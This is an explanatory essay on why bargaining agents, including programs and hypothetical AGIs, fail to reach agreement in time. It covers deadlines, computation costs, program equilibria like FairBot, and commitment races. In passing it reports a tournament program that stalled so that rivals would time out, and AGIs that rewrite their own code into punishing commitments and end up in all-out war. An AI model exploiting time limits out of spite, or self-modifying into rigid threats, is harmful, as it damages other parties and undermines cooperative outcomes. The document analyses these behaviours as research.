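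Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove explained last-minute agreements and missed deadlines in 1993 with a model in which offers take an unpredictable time to arrive. Waiting carries no penalty, and an agent can delay its offer when its turn comes. If it waits until just before the deadline, the other agent has no time to make a counteroffer and so accepts. Suppose A could get 10 of the 20 surplus units by settling early, or could wait and demand all 20 in a message with an 80 percent chance of arriving in time. Waiting gives A an expected 16 units, so A waits. One time in five, the message arrives too late and they lose an agreement that both wanted.

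*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on deadlines and reports that more than half of negotiations may fail in Ma and Manove's setting, and at least a third in another model. Such failures might nearly disappear for programs on a fast and reliable channel, but unpredictable message delays would bring them back.

Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, explains how agents can wait but still reach an agreement. In his model, a randomly chosen agent makes the offer in each round, and whoever makes the last offer before the deadline can take the whole surplus. If A and B each think they have an 80 percent chance of making that offer, each expects to get 16 of the 20 units by waiting. Together they expect 32 units, which is more than any division now could give them.

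They will wait as long as the expected gain outweighs the loss from delay. If each round of waiting uses up a tenth of the remaining surplus, four rounds reduce the 32 units they expect to 21, which is more than 20, but five reduce it to 19. So they wait until the last round if there are five or fewer, and with five they lose about a third of the surplus. If there are six or more, they agree immediately. Yildiz calculates that such delay can use up as much as half of the surplus.

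Yildiz also shows that this kind of delay disappears if the deadline is random, provided the agents can make offers often and bargaining power shifts quickly between them. An agent that waits for the final moment then runs a high risk that the talks will end first. He suggests tying the deadline to an event outside the agents' control, such as inflation passing a certain level. But his explanation requires each agent to stay optimistic while knowing that the other disagrees. If Fearon is right that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, perfectly rational agents wouldn't delay for this reason unless they had private information.

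A fully rational agent may know its own deadline but not the other's. Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan studied two such agents in 1999 and found that both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that has run out of time gives up the entire surplus. If A has to stop after three hours and B after seven, they agree at the end of the third hour, and B gets the entire surplus.

Neither agent can propose a compromise before then without suggesting that it is short of time. If A offered after an hour to share the surplus, B would infer that A couldn't wait much longer and would hold out for more. So both act as if they had unlimited time. They still reach an agreement, but they reach it late, and its terms depend almost entirely on who could wait longer. They also lose whatever energy they used while waiting.

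Revealing a deadline can help the agent that has it. Once B knows that A must leave after three hours, B also knows that it has only three hours to get a deal. According to Bannikova and colleagues, the negotiators Don Moore studied were convinced that revealing their deadlines would hurt them, although in theory it wouldn't.

### Pretending to be stubborn

A rational agent may also refuse a good offer so that the other agent thinks it will never give way. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in 2000. In their model, each agent might be a stubborn type that always demands the same share, and a rational agent can imitate that type. Both agents then hold out, each hoping that the other will give up first.

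Suppose A and B each demand 15 of the 20 surplus units, so an agent that gives in gets 5. Each hour of waiting uses up about a tenth of the remaining surplus. An agent that waits another hour therefore risks about 0.5 units to gain 10 if the other gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other has at least a 5 percent chance of giving in during that hour. In equilibrium, each agent gives in at about that rate, which leaves the other just willing to keep waiting. If the two are equally likely to be stubborn, neither expects more than the 5 units it could have had by giving in at the start, so delay destroys half the surplus on average.

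Ordinary agents eventually agree. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of being truly stubborn, any ordinary agent gives in within about 92 hours. Bargaining never ends only if both agents are stubborn, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Abreu and Gul also found that the delay approaches zero as stubborn agents become very rare, if there are enough different kinds of them to imitate. The division then approaches the one in Rubinstein's model. Like the explanation based on a few possible tit-for-tat machines, this one depends on what agents believe about unusual opponents, although here their uncertainty harms them instead of helping.

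*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) adds a deadline whose exact time is uncertain. Rational agents again copy the demands of stubborn ones, and they hold out as the deadline approaches, hoping the other side will give in. Many deals therefore come shortly before the deadline, but time can also run out while two rational agents are still bluffing, leaving them with no agreement.

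A random deadline therefore makes optimistic agents agree sooner, but when agents are bluffing, it can end the bargaining before they reach a deal. Yildiz notes that it may not remove the delay in Ma and Manove's model, since agents there already wait despite the risk that their offers will arrive too late. Someone who can choose the deadline should first find out why the agents are waiting.

A group can also fail to agree because it has too few moves left. Bannikova and colleagues modelled a committee in which every member prefers any candidate to none, but only one member can change a vote at each step. Suppose seven votes out of nine are needed and the leading candidate has four. With two steps left, that candidate can reach only six, so nobody can win, however clever the members are. Rational members can foresee this and switch earlier, so the committee always chooses somebody if it starts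 with enough steps.

### What people do under a deadline

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the best-known demonstration of the deadline effect in 1988. In their bargaining experiments, agreements clustered in the final moments before the deadline. Changing the details of the experiment affected this timing much less than it affected the terms of the agreements. Giving bargainers complete information did little to speed them up, which is hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's model, where complete information leads to agreement on the first offer. Roth and colleagues suggested that people lose nothing by waiting until the very end, when they run a slight risk of missing the deadline.

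A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey measured how often that risk leads to a failure to agree. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students took the roles of two department heads dividing a salary budget. Each pair first took a general knowledge quiz. The students read in their instructions that in the past the better performer had received two thirds of the budget and the other a third. Each pair then bargained once, exchanging offers and messages freely, and both students got nothing from the budget if they failed to agree in time.

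| | 10 minutes allowed | 90 seconds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| First demands added together, as a share of the budget | 119% | 117% |
| Offers per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreements reached in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Better performer's average share | 59% | 60% |

Another 21 pairs had only 45 seconds, and 38 percent of them failed to agree. Pairs with 90 seconds still had time to exchange about five offers. The short deadline also didn't change their first demands, or how much they conceded when they did agree. Better performers tended to start from the old two-thirds split and the others from an equal one. Nearly all the pairs with ten minutes closed that gap, but many with 90 seconds ran out of time, even though they had started no further apart. The effect of the short deadline seemed strongest among pairs whose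 first demands were furthest apart.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure is harmful. Matthias Sutter and colleagues studied a game in which one person makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses it. People refused about 60 percent of offers under a tight time limit and 20 percent without one, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Federica Alberti and colleagues found that when bargaining could go on longer, people conceded less and so failed to agree more often. A 1998 review by Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues concluded that most studies found more concessions and more cooperation under higher time pressure, though the results depended on the incentives and on how many issues the negotiators had to settle.

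Data from eBay suggest that private information matters a lot in bargaining. Matthew Backus and colleagues studied haggling in more than 25 million listings on the site. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, which fits bargaining with no private information. Most of the others ended in delay or no deal, as models with private information predict. Many bargainers also split the difference between the last two offers. Existing theories don't explain this, but it may be a social norm.

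The failure rates from Bilkent are not good estimates for fully rational agents. Those students had no practice at bargaining against the clock, and some probably misjudged how long it would take. A program would know exactly how many offers it could still make. Each failure also left both students with nothing, and an agent that could foresee this would have conceded sooner. The return to normal in Sutter's repeated games suggests that inexperience causes at least some of the harm, although refusing a single offer is a simpler decision than negotiating.

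But part of the students' difficulty would remain even for perfect reasoners. Rubinstein's agents agree immediately because the rules fix who speaks when, which leaves only one division that both can rationally expect. Students who could make offers at any moment had no such rule. If the better performer firmly expects the other to settle for a third, and the other firmly expects half, both can rationally hold out until the last second. Being more intelligent wouldn't help them work out whose expectation should give way. An environment can help by setting an order of offers or a default division, and ten minutes of talk seems to have helped most of the pairs at Bilkent in the same way.

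## Check what thinking and talking cost

Ten minutes of talk helped most of the pairs at Bilkent because talking used up none of the money. Suppose each round of talks between A and B uses up 4 of their 100 units. After five rounds, 80 units are left and the surplus is gone.

Even after five rounds, agreeing is better than fighting, because a fight over the remaining 80 units would destroy another 20. Whether they should keep talking depends on how likely the next round is to produce an agreement. If that chance is q in every round, one more round uses 4 units and saves 20 with probability q, so it is worthwhile for the two together when q is above 0.2. At 0.25, they need four rounds and keep 84 units on average, compared with 80 after an immediate fight, although about 24 percent of such talks last longer than five rounds. At 0.15, they should fight at once, even though both know that some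 agreement would be better.

Private information can keep that chance low, as in the previous section. The number of possible agreements can too.

### Finding an agreement among many

So far, A and B have known every possible agreement and what it was worth to them, which is reasonable for 100 identical units. But if they have to settle ten issues, such as borders, water and arms, with four options for each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible packages. With twenty issues there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that evaluates a million packages a second would need about one second for ten issues, nearly 13 days for twenty and more than 36,000 years for thirty.

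A and B have to search through whole packages only when the issues interact, for instance if a border is worth more to A when A also controls the water. If the value of each option doesn't depend on the other issues, they can pick the best option on each issue separately once they have decided how much weight to give each side's interests. They then compare 40 options instead of a million packages.

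They also need only a package that both prefer to fighting, not the best one. If one package in 1,000 qualifies, they will find one after about 1,000 random tries on average. At 0.01 units a try, the search uses an average of 10 units, or half the surplus. If only one package in 2,000 qualifies, the average search uses all 20. Judging a real case therefore requires knowing how rare acceptable agreements are and what it takes to test one, not just the total number of packages.

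### Choosing what to think about

Agents with limited computing time also have to decide which problem to work on, and that choice affects their bargaining position. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats the choice as a strategic move. Its example is two delivery companies that could drive fewer miles by pooling their vans and deliveries. Neither company can compute the best routes exactly, but each has a program that finds better routes the longer it runs. Until a deadline, each company can work on its own routes, the other's routes or a joint plan. They can't communicate while they compute. At the deadline, one company makes a single offer, which the other accepts or refuses.

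B should spend all its time looking for better routes of its own, because A will offer B only as much as B could earn alone.

A's choice is simple if both companies know in advance how good a plan each hour of computing will produce. Suppose that in ten hours A could find a plan of its own worth 50, B could find one of its own worth 30, or A could find a joint plan worth 75. After paying B 30, A would keep only 45 from the joint plan, so A works on its own routes and the companies never pool. If ten hours produced a joint plan worth 100, A would keep 70 and would work only on that plan. The best possible joint plan might be worth 100 in both cases, but if nobody can find it before the deadline, the companies can't reach that agreement, even though neither is hiding anything or would break its word.

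Even when A and B pool, some computing is wasted, because B has spent ten hours on routes that nobody will drive. They might have found a better joint plan by working on it together, but B would then have had little to fall back on, and A could have offered it very little.

A less obvious trap appears if the companies don't know who will make the offer. Suppose a coin toss decides, and each company has two hours. One hour is enough to find the best routes of its own, worth 10, and without that hour it has nothing to fall back on. A joint plan is worth 15 after one hour of one company's work and 28 after two. Under Larson and Sandholm's rules, the companies can expect these payoffs:

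| | B spends both hours on the joint plan | B spends one hour on each |
|---|---|---|
| A spends both hours on the joint plan | A 14, B 14 | A 9, B 12.5 |
| A spends one hour on each | A 12.5, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

If A expects B to work only on the joint plan, A should do the same and get 14 instead of 12.5. If A expects B to divide its time, A should divide its own and get 10 instead of 9. So they can end up stuck in the bottom right cell, where neither has a joint plan worth adopting and they lose 8 units between them. A short conversation beforehand might prevent this. Larson and Sandholm left bargaining during the computation for later work, along with the case where computing uses up something of value.

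### How much honest agents need to say

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest, rational agents who start with the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If their estimates of something are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. The theorem doesn't establish how long they take to reach agreement. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that the conversation doesn't have to be absurdly long, although he initially suspected it might.

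In the basic procedure, two agents take turns announcing their current estimates of a number between 0 and 1, and each revises its own estimate after hearing the other's. Let ε be the largest gap they will tolerate and δ the chance they will accept of ending up further apart than that. They need at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. The proof tracks the square of the estimates, averaged over all the situations the agents consider possible. As long as they are still too likely to disagree by more than ε, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't go above 1, so the messages that raise it must run out.

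This applies to the overconfident A and B from the first section, who each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. A therefore estimates A's chance at 0.7, while B estimates it at 0.3, and a deal is possible only if these estimates differ by less than 0.2. They need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000, messages to have a 90 percent chance of narrowing the difference to 0.1. If each message uses a thousandth of a unit, the conversation uses at most one unit, but if each message uses 4 units, five messages leave no surplus.

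The messages can also be short. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that exact estimates could take unlimited space to write out, but Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. Each agent reports only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to the one an outsider would make after hearing every message so far. His bound on the number of messages is about 3,000 times larger for this version, though he didn't try to tighten it. Two computers could easily exchange three million two-bit messages, though diplomats could not.

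The result holds only if the agents are honest, and A and B each have a reason to exaggerate their strength. They must also start from the same beliefs. The 90 percent chance is relative to those beliefs, so it may mean little if they are badly wrong. Even when the agents reach similar estimates of who would win, they still have to choose a division.

Working out each message is much harder than sending it. An agent that reasons perfectly has to consider every state the world might be in, and 10,000 bits of relevant knowledge allow 2 to the power of 10,000 states. Aaronson gives a method for limited agents to imitate perfect ones so closely that nobody could distinguish the two by what they say and know. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already a billion in the example. Aaronson concedes that the method isn't practical,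 though he expects better ones.

The way agents talk can also matter more than how much they have to tell each other. Aaronson describes a case where announcing estimates in turn takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different procedure needs only two short ones. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) reports that agents who use Aumann's kind of exchange to settle on the best action can end up sending arbitrarily many bits, even in games that require little communication. So when agents fail to agree in time, a better procedure might solve the problem without a longer deadline.

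Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that when agents each know only their own payoffs, the number of bits they must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium, the kind described earlier, can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For 30 agents with two actions each, the full list of one agent's payoffs has more than a billion entries. Reaching a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents follow a shared signal as drivers follow a traffic light, takes communication that grows only polynomially. The exponential growth matters little for two agents like A and B, and mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so reaching one needn't benefit anyone. But in a crowded environment, a shared signal might greatly reduce how much agents need to communicate.

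| Task | What makes it grow | How fast it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for two honest agents to reach similar estimates | Accuracy required | Slowly: at most 1/(δε²) |
| Computing time to imitate perfect reasoners in that conversation | Accuracy required | Explosively |
| Comparing options when the issues are separate | Number of issues | Slowly: 40 options for ten issues, 80 for twenty |
| Comparing packages when the issues interact | Number of issues | Explosively: a million for ten, a trillion for twenty |
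| Communication to reach a Nash equilibrium | Number of agents | Explosively in the worst case |
| Communication to reach a correlated equilibrium | Number of agents | Polynomially |

### Programs that read each other's code

A shortage of computing time can also stop two agents from trusting each other. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma only once, and each submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. This takes almost no computing time, but adding a single comment to one copy makes both defect.

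*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

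When FairBot plays against another FairBot, both cooperate if they can search for long enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each program seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none got it right at first.

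The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If one can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then one can prove S itself. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads FairBot's code can see that a proof of S would make both programs cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that S has a proof. The argument behind it uses a statement L that refers to itself, "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard way of constructing such statements. It then goes like this:

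1. Suppose L has a proof. Then one can also prove that L has a proof.
2. Putting this fact together with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
4. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what L states, so steps 1 to 3 have proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by the same steps both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. Most of the proof it needs has a fixed length, but the proof has to include the number k, which takes more digits as k grows. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of k, while the space allowed for it grows with k itself. Critch proves that beyond some threshold, which he doesn't calculate, the proof fits and the two programs cooperate. If k is too small for any proof, they defect.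 The argument requires that proving "this proof exists" doesn't take vastly more characters than the proof itself, which Critch thinks is realistic for practical systems.

Two FairBots that fail to cooperate would therefore do so if they had more time. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 1 each when their search limit is below the threshold and 3 each when it is above, with nothing else changed. Critch's theorem also covers programs that aren't copies of each other, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and allows longer proofs against an opponent with longer code.

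More computing time can also stop agents from cooperating. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it can only search proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than that. If it can search proofs of up to a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two copies of this program cooperate if their limit is tiny. But Löb's theorem works just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so once the limit is large enough, each copy finds a proof that the other will defect, and both defect. Before concluding that two agents need more computing time, one should therefore check what they do when a search fails.

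Even a proof of limited length can take a very long time to find. The example programs of Critch and colleagues try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10 to the power of 30 strings of 100 characters, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years. Practical theorem-provers search more cleverly. The agents could also skip most of the search by sending each other the proof, since checking a proof is far quicker than finding it and doesn't require trusting the sender. An environment that lets programs exchange messages before they choose might therefore make cooperation possible with much less energy.

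### Simulating the opponent

Proofs may be useless against some opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Agents that want to merge would have the same trouble checking their successor. The alternative to a proof is to run the opponent's program and see what it does.

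If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, after about 20 levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defected against this program would get 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2 instead of 3.

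The small probability works much like the chance that a repeated game ends after the current round. Defecting would be the better choice only if this probability were above 0.5. That threshold corresponds to the continuation probability of 0.5 that grim trigger needed. A time limit does little harm here if it allows enough levels. If it allows 100, the programs run out of time in about 0.6 percent of games.

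With three players, though, each simulation usually has to start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels each one simulates. The programs are then certain to finish, but their average running time can still be infinite because the rare long runs are so long. A three-player game that goes 20 levels deep takes about 3.3 trillion runs under the rules of their program. Only 60 of these simulations are distinct, so a program that stores its results can avoid nearly all of that work. Its average running time is finite and grows only polynomially as the chance of stopping at each level gets smaller. The obstacle here was wasteful programming, and a fixed amount of energy that is too little for the first method might easily be enough for the second.

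Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain some agreements that programs can sustain by comparing each other's code.

### Who loses when computing runs out

The environment also determines what happens to an agent that thinks for too long. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) replaces the deadline with a gradual loss. Each step of computation multiplies a program's payoff by a number slightly below 1, such as 1 minus a trillionth, and a program that never finishes gets nothing.

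In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program first checks that the other's code matches the agreed code. If it doesn't, the program simulates the other and chooses the action that lowers the other's payoff most. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that keep to the agreement each get 3 minus the loss from checking, and a program that breaks it gets at most 1. The check is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than about 1.1 trillion steps. A program that cooperated without checking would save a little time, but its code would no longer match, so the other program would defect against it.

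This works only if each agent has something to lose. An agent that can get its full payoff by acting at once, whatever the other does, has no reason to check anything first. Agreements that depend on its checking will fail, no matter how little computation the checking takes.

Fortnow also applies the idea to chess, scoring a win as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 1. If payoffs shrink at the same rate as before, a player who needed more than about 4.6 trillion steps to find a certain win would do better to resign immediately. A sensible player looks a few moves ahead and picks a move that seems good. Agents seeking an agreement should presumably also take an acceptable package early.

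A 2013 LessWrong tournament used a hard time limit instead. Its 21 entrants wrote programs that played a one-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. Each program could read its opponent's code and had 10 seconds to answer. If it ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had defected against them. The organiser meant this to stop anyone from gaining by stalling or by making an opponent stall.

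One entrant found a use for stalling anyway. His program waited nine seconds before defecting against most opponents, so any program that tried to simulate it more than once would run out of time. The opponent then scored 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. His program scored 1 either way, but the prize went to the highest total, so lowering a rival's score could help him win. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns that rewards based on ranking encourage this kind of spite. When someone later ran the tournament another 100 times, his program had the best average, but it is unclear how much stalling contributed.

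Another LessWrong user wrote a version that gives each program a stock of fuel instead of a time limit. If a program runs out of fuel before choosing a move, both players score 0, so a program that made its opponent run out would lose a point too. A program can limit how much fuel it uses to simulate its opponent. If the simulation needs more than that, the program is notified and can choose a move with its remaining fuel.

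## Check whether agents commit before they have thought

Running out of time or energy can cut an agent's thinking short, but an agent may also choose to stop early because committing first would get it a better deal. The ability to make binding promises would have solved several of the earlier problems. For example, a rising B could have secured a declining A's cooperation by committing to concessions. But the same ability also lets an agent commit to refusing a bargain.

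### Two demands that don't fit together

The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of it in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He had earlier written that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

Suppose A visibly commits to fighting unless it gets at least 68 of the 100 units. B expects 30 from a fight and can get 32 by agreeing, so it agrees. If B instead commits first to getting at least 48, A accepts 52. Whoever commits first gets 18 of the 20 surplus units, and the other agent gets 2.

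Now suppose each agent must decide before seeing what the other has done. If both bind themselves, their demands total 116 units when only 100 are available, and neither can back down.

| | B binds itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | A 50, B 30 | A 68, B 32 |
| A stays flexible | A 52, B 48 | A 60, B 40 |

A does better by committing unless it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to commit too. If both know that A will be the one to commit, B gives in and there is no fight. But if nothing distinguishes them, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits 80 percent of the time. They then fight 64 percent of the time, and each gains 3.6 units on average instead of 10. Smaller demands lead to far fewer fights. If the first to commit took only 12 of the 20 surplus units, each would commit 20 percent of the time and they would fight 4 percent of the time.

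Real commitments don't always hold. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who can still back down from incompatible demands, but face a penalty for doing so. Each bargainer knows only its own penalty. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium includes some chance of it when a high penalty is unlikely.

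A simplified version shows why they aren't. Suppose an agent that tries to bind itself succeeds with probability s, and otherwise finds that it can back down without losing anything. A successful attempt brings 18 units if the other agent is still flexible. As long as s is below 0.8, trying is better whatever the other does. So both try, and with probability s² both succeed and get stuck.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a fight | Average gain for each |
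|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 5.1 |

Each would gain 10 if neither tried. Above 0.8, there is again an equilibrium in which only one of them tries and they never fight. So weak commitments make fights rare in this example, but they also remove the equilibria in which the agents never fight.

If agents know how much they would lose by backing down, a moderate demand is safer than a greedy one. Suppose A and B have both committed to demands over a surplus of 20 units, but A could go back on its word and lose 5 units. A would do that to get 8 units of the surplus, but not to get 2. B therefore does better to demand 12 units than 18.

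### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may enter a *commitment race*, rushing to bind themselves before they have learned or thought enough, and that the results could be disastrous. He is writing about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat, even one made just to exploit it. Among people, a reputation for giving in usually attracts more threats, which is a reason to resist, but Kokotajlo thinks this reason may be too weak when the stakes are very high.

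Whether an agent commits "first" can depend on what it knows about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. Before B has thought about A, it can bind itself to demand 48. Once B learns that A has committed to 68, its best choice is to take 32. Learning a true and relevant fact has made B worse off, because A could predict how B would respond to it. As a pair, they would do better to study each other and the problem before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

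Kokotajlo is especially concerned about agents that rewrite themselves to be *updateless*, meaning they stick to the policy that looked best before they learned about their situation. He compares this to making many commitments at once. An agent can't work out every consequence of such a policy in advance, so it has to decide how long to think before adopting it. Meanwhile, other agents may be predicting its thoughts.

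In his main example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while, then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but one regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair deal, and they often agree. In the usual example, both give A 60 units and B 40. But suppose B has no use for more than 40 units. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains, so each still gains 10 and the split stays at 60 to 40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. A could gain at most 20 and B at most 10, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, and the split is 63.3 to 36.7. If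 A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands exceed the stock by 3.3 units, and they fight a war that destroys 20.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this problem and make better commitments, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit while they still know too little, perhaps less than people now know about the problem. He also argues that the relative rarity of threats and ruinous fights among people may not carry over to AGIs, because an AGI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, others might find that commitment more credible, and some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against.

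This is a thought experiment. Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is a big one, although in 2020 he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about. How big it is depends largely on whether rational agents would give in to whoever commits first.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. His example is a game where two players can share $10 but get nothing if they disagree. If the other player demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would do better to ask for $5, however early they committed to demanding $6.

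B could use the same policy against A. If B thinks 60 to 40 is fair, a fair deal gives A 10 units more than it expects from fighting. B divides 10 by the gain A is demanding and accepts A's demand with a probability slightly below the result.

| A demands | A's gain if B accepts | B accepts just under | Average loss from fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 11 | 91% | 1.8 |
| 63.3 | 13.3 | 75% | 5 |
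| 68 | 18 | 56% | 8.9 |

B loses something by refusing, because even 32 units is better than a fight. But if A knows B's policy, it has no reason to demand more than 60. The policy also makes war less likely when the disagreement is honest. Kokotajlo's AGIs, with their two definitions of fairness, would now fight a quarter of the time instead of always.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to avoid even that. An agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than the first agent considers fair. Suppose you and another player get 8 points each without a deal. You think a fair deal gives each of you 12, but the other player thinks it gives you 11 and them 13. You refuse their deal, because accepting it would reward people for holding ideas about fairness that favor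 themselves. But you can accept 10 for you and 11 for them, because you both do better than without a deal and they still get less than the 12 you consider fair.

A and B could do this by discarding some units. B accepts less than 40 only if A gets less than 60, and A accepts less than 63.3 only if B gets less than 36.7. They can therefore settle for just under 60 for A and just under 36.7 for B, and discard a little over 3.3 units. That is about as much as they disagree by, while a war would destroy 20.

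A commenter proposed giving each agent exactly what the other considers its fair share, which wastes the least. But A's share would then depend only on B's opinion, so A could take a harsher view of what B deserves without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by lowering the other side's payoff with each further concession, so the agent with the more extreme view loses by holding it.

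These policies have two difficulties. The first is that A may not know which kind of agent it is facing. If some agents accept anything, A can gain by demanding 68 even when B refuses often. When 10 percent of agents always accept, B must accept no more than about 51 percent of the time to keep A from gaining. When half of them always accept, B can accept only 11 percent of the time. When more than five ninths do, A gains from the demand even if B always refuses. Yudkowsky noted in the comments that the penalties must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make unfair demands worthwhile.

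The other difficulty is that A can reason in the same way. It can decide that 68 is fair and punish B for disagreeing, hoping that B will find it easier to adopt A's idea of fairness than to keep its own. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't do this, and that he would refuse anyone who did. Refusing protects him from exploitation but doesn't prevent the conflict. An intelligent agent may also carry out a damaging threat because it committed to it earlier, when the gamble looked good. Yudkowsky accepted that he didn't know how to resolve a basic problem here, and that he had described what a solution should look like rather than derived one.

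### Whether anything forces agents to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, challenged the idea that agents have to hurry (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The post is mostly about agents that never meet and bargain by simulating each other. According to its author, such an agent can think as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other's commitment and before it has used so much computing that others can no longer simulate it.

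If both agents commit without looking, their demands may still overlap, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose each demands 51 percent of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51.

1. Each takes 50 percent, and the other destroys 1 point of it, which leaves 49.
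2. Each is now 2 points short of its demand, so it destroys 1 more point of the other's share, which leaves 48.
3. Each is now 3 points short, so the penalty rises by another half point, and so on in ever smaller steps.

The process ends at 47 percent each. A share of 47 is 4 points short, so the penalty is 2, and 49 − 2 is 47. The second penalty deters greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent in case the other made a modest demand, and still keep 49 percent if the other didn't.

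The two agents have lost 6 percent of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2 percent. Under the same rule, each agent loses 3 points for every point above 50 that both demand. If both demand 55 percent, each gets 35, and if both demand 60, each gets 20. So the rule works well if the agents' ideas of fairness are already close. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands accurately, but gave little argument for this.

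The author became less confident within days. In an update on 13 April, the author estimated a 75 percent chance that the solution worked. The concern was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw involves an opponent that has turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum", meaning that it makes one demand and can't respond to anything. Suppose B adds an exception to its commitment, so that it gives in to such a rock, but only if the rock committed without knowing about the exception. B does better with the exception, since refusing a rock gains it nothing. The exception also seems safe, because agents that didn't know about it can't have become rocks to exploit it. But if many agents reason like B, anyone who hasn't thought the matter through wins by becoming a rock,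 so agents again benefit from ignorance and haste.

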